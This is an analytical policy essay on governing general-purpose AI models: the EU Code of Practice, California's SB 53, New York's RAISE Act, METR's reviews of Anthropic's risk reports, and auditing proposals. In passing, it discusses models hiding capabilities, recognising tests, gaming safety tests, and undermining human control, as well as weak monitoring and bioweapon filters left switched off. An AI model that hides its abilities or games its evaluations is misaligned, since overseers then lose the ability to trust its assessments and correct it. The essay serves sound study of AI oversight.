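The CV firm's tool runs on another company's language model, and that company follows few of the steps the firm went through. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not provide for notified bodies, CE marking or declarations of conformity. It sets out duties in general terms, and no harmonised standard explains how to meet them. Developers have largely written their own rules for testing models and deciding whether to release them. A European code of practice and American state laws now require some developers to follow their own rules.

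### Why product assessment fits these models poorly

Product assessment starts from an intended purpose. The CV firm knows how recruiters will use its ranking, so it can count the strong applicants the tool leaves out. But the language model the tool is built on also drafts school essays, corrects software and answers questions about chemistry. No sample of test questions represents all of these uses, and a hospital or school would learn very little from an average error rate across them.

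Unlike a kettle, a language model can be dangerous without anything in it failing. If it gives accurate instructions for growing a pathogen, making it more accurate makes it more dangerous. The danger also depends on how people use the model, since they may connect it to new tools or find a way of prompting it that nobody tried before release.

Developers also release new models faster than assessors could certify them. If certification took as long as it usually does for medical devices in Europe, a developer would probably be selling a different model by the time it finished.

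Product law mostly applies once a product goes on sale, but a developer's staff may use a model long before that. Much of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns harm that could begin with the company's own use of its models. A check at the point of sale would miss Model 2, an internal model that the report also covers and that Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

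### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has a chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to models with systemic risk.

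The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that Meta and the major Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them.

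Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company already follows it. The European Commission accepted that signatories might need time to put all the measures in place, for example those on cybersecurity.

### From identifying a risk to deciding on release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to first write a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework must define the company's risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier and its criteria for accepting a risk. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy and review the framework at least once a year.

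At least before it puts a model on the market, the company goes through four steps.

1. **It identifies the risks.** Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company looks for others and writes scenarios for each.
2. **It analyses each risk.** It gathers information from sources such as past incidents and research papers, tests the model, works out how the harm could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
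3. **It decides whether the risks are acceptable** under the criteria in its own framework.
4. **If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.**

The company has also committed to deciding on this basis whether to keep developing, selling or using the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training.

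The third step is the hardest to check. Suppose a developer gives 100 volunteers a harmless task that resembles part of making a biological weapon. Five of the 50 who work without the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 50 who use it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 28. One company could conclude that the test showed no clear effect and release the model, while another could conclude that the model might more than triple the success rate and withhold it. The Code doesn't specify how much help is too much, so either company could cite its own framework to justify its decision.

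The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or can't find a qualified evaluator. The safety comparison covers benchmark results and features such as the model's architecture, and is usually possible only between models from the same provider. Relying on a comparison with an earlier model makes small updates easier to release, but an error in the first assessment could carry over to later models.

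### Responsibility inside the company

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles that a signatory must assign.

| Role | Who might hold it | Task before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board | Question whether management is controlling the risks |
| Risk ownership | The heads of research and product | Manage the risks that their own work creates |
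| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Help the risk owners and challenge their assessments |
| Risk assurance | The head of internal audit | Check whether the other arrangements work |

The roles separate the people who want to release the model from those who check it. The Code also requires the company to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. A risk officer needs computing power, for example, to repeat a test she doubts.

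The Commission published the report on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code, because companies needed clarification, especially about how to assign the roles. The report includes a detailed checklist, but people whose pay or shares depend on the company's success can hold all four roles, so the arrangement is still mostly a first-party check.

### The Code's legal weight and the AI Office's powers

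Following the Code gives no presumption of conformity because the Act attaches that effect to harmonised standards. Until such standards exist, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following it is not "conclusive evidence". The AI Office could therefore find that a provider had carried out every measure in the Code and still broken the law.

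It is reasonable that signing the Code gives no presumption of conformity, given how much the Code leaves to the company. A presumption would protect the company's own judgement about acceptable risk, whereas a harmonised standard would normally contain requirements that others had agreed. Signing still has practical advantages, because the AI Office can concentrate on whether a signatory keeps to the Code, and the Commission can take the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine.

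The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, seek access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027 (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives both dates).

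A recall can't retrieve a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. For open models, the decision made before release therefore matters much more than any power to act afterwards.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models they use internally.

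The law focuses on catastrophic risks, roughly those where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. For each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

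New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The bill legislators passed that June would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The main duties are due to apply from 1 January 2027.

| | EU rules and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
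|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
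| Certificate needed before release | No | No | No |

The public can read more under the American laws, but the fines are small for companies with revenue in the billions. A computing threshold can also miss dangerous models, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train may use fewer than 10²⁶ operations to build a model as capable as those above the threshold.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

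By October 2026 the argument had moved to a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the bill would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, argued that the bill would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

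### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. Anthropic's August 2026 report is similar to a safety case for a driverless vehicle. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that safeguards would probably stop most harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

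Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept their conclusions.

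They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also said its monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested.

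The reviewers therefore agreed with the rating but had limited confidence in the case for it. A model that is safe because it isn't capable enough may have a more capable successor within months, and the same evidence would then give little reassurance. The word "low" also has no agreed meaning, so Anthropic and METR could both use it while having very different probabilities in mind.

METR had found a similar problem in the previous report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. For example, the company had surveyed its staff about the model and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It was persuaded partly by evidence that emerged after the model's release, which Anthropic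 could not have used when deciding to release it.

By November METR had much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information.

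METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic used that right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

The October reviewers could publish everything they wrote, but they had seen little. The November team saw far more and had to withhold much of it. The greater access probably improved METR's judgement, but readers can check less of the basis for it.

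A more specific disagreement came with the wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff and no power that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The published criticism suggests that METR is willing to contradict the company, but it doesn't resolve the objection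 about power, because METR can't delay a release or insist on better evidence.

### Proposals for graded audits and licensed verifiers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous verification of a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels would let an investor or a government see how much an audit could have found. METR's October review, which relied on one company document, would rank near the bottom of such a scale, and its November work would rank higher.

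A higher level would also let auditors check what a company does as well as what it writes. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were switched off for 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but an auditor with access to its systems could have found the gap much sooner by running a harmless test request through each route to the models. The highest level is still largely an ambition because nobody has an established way to detect determined deception about a model's training.

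In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science is not yet ready for the auditing people are discussing. She has worked on METR's investigations but writes in her own name. She considers most company safety claims too vague to verify, so she wants outside investigators to first produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safeguards that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly. The redactions of November 2026 show how difficult publishing this evidence will be, since a detail that helps scientists understand a risk may also help a rival build a stronger model.

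In a second proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggest that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy a licensed regulator's services, and the government could withdraw its licence if the results were poor. A private regulator could replace an outdated test in weeks, whereas the EU's standards bodies take years to revise a standard.

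This would give verifiers the legal backing that METR lacks, but they would compete for very few clients. A verifier with two large developers as clients could lose half its income by being too strict with one of them. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common fund. That would remove much of the competition from the market, but it would be worth it to stop verifiers from competing on leniency.

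Lawmakers would also have to decide what legal effect a verifier's approval should have. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. This would persuade more companies to seek certification, but if a verifier carelessly approved a developer, people harmed by that developer's models would bear the cost.

### Whether companies set their own pass mark

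The Code and both state laws let developers set the decisive thresholds, and SB 53 may even encourage them to promise less. A developer that promises to stop training at a certain danger level can be fined if it continues, but one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" runs little risk of a fine.

Calvin's criticism of Anthropic gives some support to this concern. He objects that the third version of the company's main safety policy dropped the commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. He also says that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's August report also lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds aren't necessarily looser,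 but Anthropic can change them itself, whereas a kettle maker can't rewrite the test for its own wiring.

The main argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones. According to Cotra, there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on safety tests. A standard that took four years to write could force developers to run tests they knew were useless, and would protect developers that passed them.

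This is a strong argument against fixing test methods, but it doesn't show that the developer should also decide how much risk is acceptable. The essential requirements in EU product law already separate these two decisions, and New York's abandoned ban on unreasonable risk would have done the same. "Unreasonable" is vague enough that developers would have had trouble predicting how a court would read it, but the court, rather than the company that wanted to release the model, would ultimately have decided whether a risk was acceptable.

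Competition is another reason not to let each company set its own threshold. If one developer holds back a model that its rival would release, it loses customers and the public gains little protection. Cotra herself expects the industry to need shared standards, enforced uniformly and across borders, once there is enough evidence to write them.

Until then, legislators could limit developers' freedom to change the pass mark, even without prescribing a test. They could require a developer to set its threshold before it tests a model, and to judge the model by that threshold even if it adopts a new one for the next model. An outside reviewer with access to the results could decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have continued as planned until METR's doubt about the early-warning threshold had been answered.
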